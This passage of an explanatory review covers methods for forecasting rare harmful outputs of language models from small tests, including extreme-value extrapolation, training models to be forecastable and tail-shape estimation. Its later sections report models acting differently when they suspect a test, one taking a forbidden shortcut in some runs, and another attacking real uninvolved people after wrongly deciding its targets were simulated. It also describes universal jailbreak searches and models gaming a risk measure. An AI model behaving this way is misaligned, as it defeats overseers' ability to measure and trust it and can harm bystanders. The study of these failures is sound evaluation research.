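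The factor of 47 is an average dominated by a few extreme results. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the average to reach 47, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even those misses were small in percentage points. But a developer with a single test can't tell whether its forecast is one of the bad ones.

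A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest query risk were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, while assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test was wrong by a factor of 3. However, these deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and Jones and colleagues tested no forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond its data. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 prompts to a day's use of a model that answers billions would mean extrapolating about six orders of magnitude.

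### Forecasts for new wordings

Angell and colleagues tried a different forecast with their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, 25 of each, whose query risks they had estimated by importance sampling. These estimates covered any harmful answer, not just a fixed sentence. They put a random 30% of the prompts in a test set and the other 70% in a simulated deployment, and predicted the deployment's worst query risk with

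P(highest query risk among n prompts > τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

where F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a query risk of at most τ. If 1% of the test prompts have a query risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one like that. The predictions agreed closely with the deployment set at several thresholds.

This was a much easier test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split almost certainly puts versions of every request in both. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not for new requests. Angell and colleagues also took F directly from the test data, without a Gumbel or any other extreme-value formula. If no test prompt has a risk above τ, their method gives a zero chance of exceeding τ in a deployment of any size.

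### Real prompts, and models trained to be forecastable

Forecasting is harder with prompts from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A prompt's risk was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

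They trace forecast errors to three causes. The first is chance, which affects every model and tends to make forecasts too high when the scores are plotted in the usual way. The second is a tail that bends away from a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of prompt that occurs in deployment but not in the test, which makes the forecast too low.

This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. On each dangerous topic, one model wrote all the prompts from the same instruction, so a small sample was likely to include every important kind of prompt. People who use a chatbot send a much wider mixture.

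If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, made the forecast, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a trial without safeguards, the prediction's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

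Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error on a logarithmic scale was about eight times smaller. Both this method and ordinary safety training made leaks far rarer, but ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

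The advantage was smaller elsewhere. For a program that had to avoid traps in a simulated grid, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for a better score reduced it by a factor of 15. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version left the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

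Training against a measure of risk can also teach a model to lower the measured risk without becoming safer. In the password game, the measure covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model with 4 billion parameters and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. But they tested only the kinds of prompts used in training. A kind of attack that no one has thought of would be missing from both the training data and the test.

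### Estimating the shape of a tail

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested a different use of extreme value theory. Zhou examined whether two models with practically the same average harm, both overall and in their worst tenth of answers (the CVaR), could still have different tail indices. If so, the tail index would capture a difference that the mean and CVaR do not.

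Before the main runs, Zhou set the checks that any such claim had to pass. The two models' averages had to match within set limits, there had to be enough extreme results, the theoretical curve had to fit them, and the estimated tail index had to stay about the same when the threshold for "extreme" moved slightly. If these checks passed, a difference in tail index counted only if it was above 0.10 and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of every completion.

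The checks caught three false positives:

- **Too few extreme results.** In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot's 100 extreme results had fitted the theoretical curve well, so a good fit alone would not have exposed the error.
- **A ceiling on the scores.** The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and many bunched up just below it. The estimated tail indices were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests extremely heavy tails. After Zhou converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no ceiling, and looked at the top 1%, they were between −0.18 and 0.
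- **A lucky threshold.** Of five thresholds, one produced an apparent difference of 0.139 between two models. It disappeared at the neighbouring thresholds, because one model's estimate fluctuated by more than that.

No pair of models passed all the checks. Zhou then scored the same completions by how improbable their wording was under another language model. The theoretical curve didn't fit any model's extreme results on this scale, so the claim failed again before the tail indices could be compared.

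This is weak evidence that the models' tails have the same shape. Under the toxicity classifier, only one pair had averages close enough to compare, and its tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the limit. In Zhou's simulations, the checks detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

The result undermines the claim that an estimated tail index separates models that look alike on average and in their worst tenth, but it doesn't show that forecasts of the highest query risk fail. Jones and colleagues assume that the tail index is zero instead of estimating it, fit a line, and compare the forecast with held-out prompts. A forecast can pass that comparison even if there are far too few data to establish the exact shape of the tail.

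But the assumed shape of the tail matters more the further the line extends. Suppose the tail index in the earlier example were 0.1 instead of 0, with the same slope at 10,000 prompts. The highest query risk would then be 3.7% instead of 1.7% among a million prompts, and 53% instead of 16% among 100 million. With an index of −0.1 and the same slope, it would be 0.8% and 4%. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in the tail index between two models takes at least 1,570 extreme results from each, but the forecast uses only ten.

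### When deployment differs from the test

All these forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker breaks this assumption by adapting each prompt to the model's previous answers. Someone who finds a prompt that only one user in a billion would write can send it a thousand times, or publish it. The highest query risk among a million random prompts therefore doesn't predict what the attacker can achieve.

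The time skilled testers need to find a failure is a more relevant measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the institute's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That is a large improvement, but experts still found a weakness within hours, and extrapolating from results on randomly drawn prompts would not have predicted how long they would take.

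New uses cause a similar problem without any attacker. Suppose that after release, one prompt in 10,000 comes from a new kind of work at which the model often fails. A test of 1,000 prompts, even if drawn from the new mixture, would have a 90% chance of including none of these, while a million prompts from users would include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk can be almost identical by common measures of distance and still differ by any amount in the far tail. In the password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they tested only the mildest family of prompts and deployed the model on the others. Their training corrected this, but only because it included samples of the harsher prompts.

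A forecast also applies to only one version of a model. In a version of the password game with stricter instructions, 200 steps of the gentler training lowered the highest probability of a leak about 400-fold on average, while the model's probabilities for its next words barely changed overall. That update made the model safer, but it shows that the highest risks can change a lot while ordinary behaviour hardly changes. Developers therefore need to measure query risks again after updating a model.

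### Models that suspect a test

Even when the test uses the same prompts as deployment, the forecast can fail if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Models now often have this suspicion. The think tank IAPS notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

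A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it had treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

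A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The post calls the work very tentative. If a model did behave this way, a test that it recognised would understate its failure rate about fivefold, and adding more prompts would not correct the error.

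Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. During a cybersecurity test at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) reproduced the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A tester therefore can't correct a forecast by adding a fixed margin for suspicion, because the forecast may be too high or too low.

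Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, measuring query risks on the prompts users send. The developer could refit the line as prompts arrive and estimate how much longer the model can run before the highest risk passes a set limit. This would make the test prompts more like those in deployment and shorten the extrapolation. The model might still suspect a test, though, because estimating a query risk means running the same prompt many times outside the original conversation.
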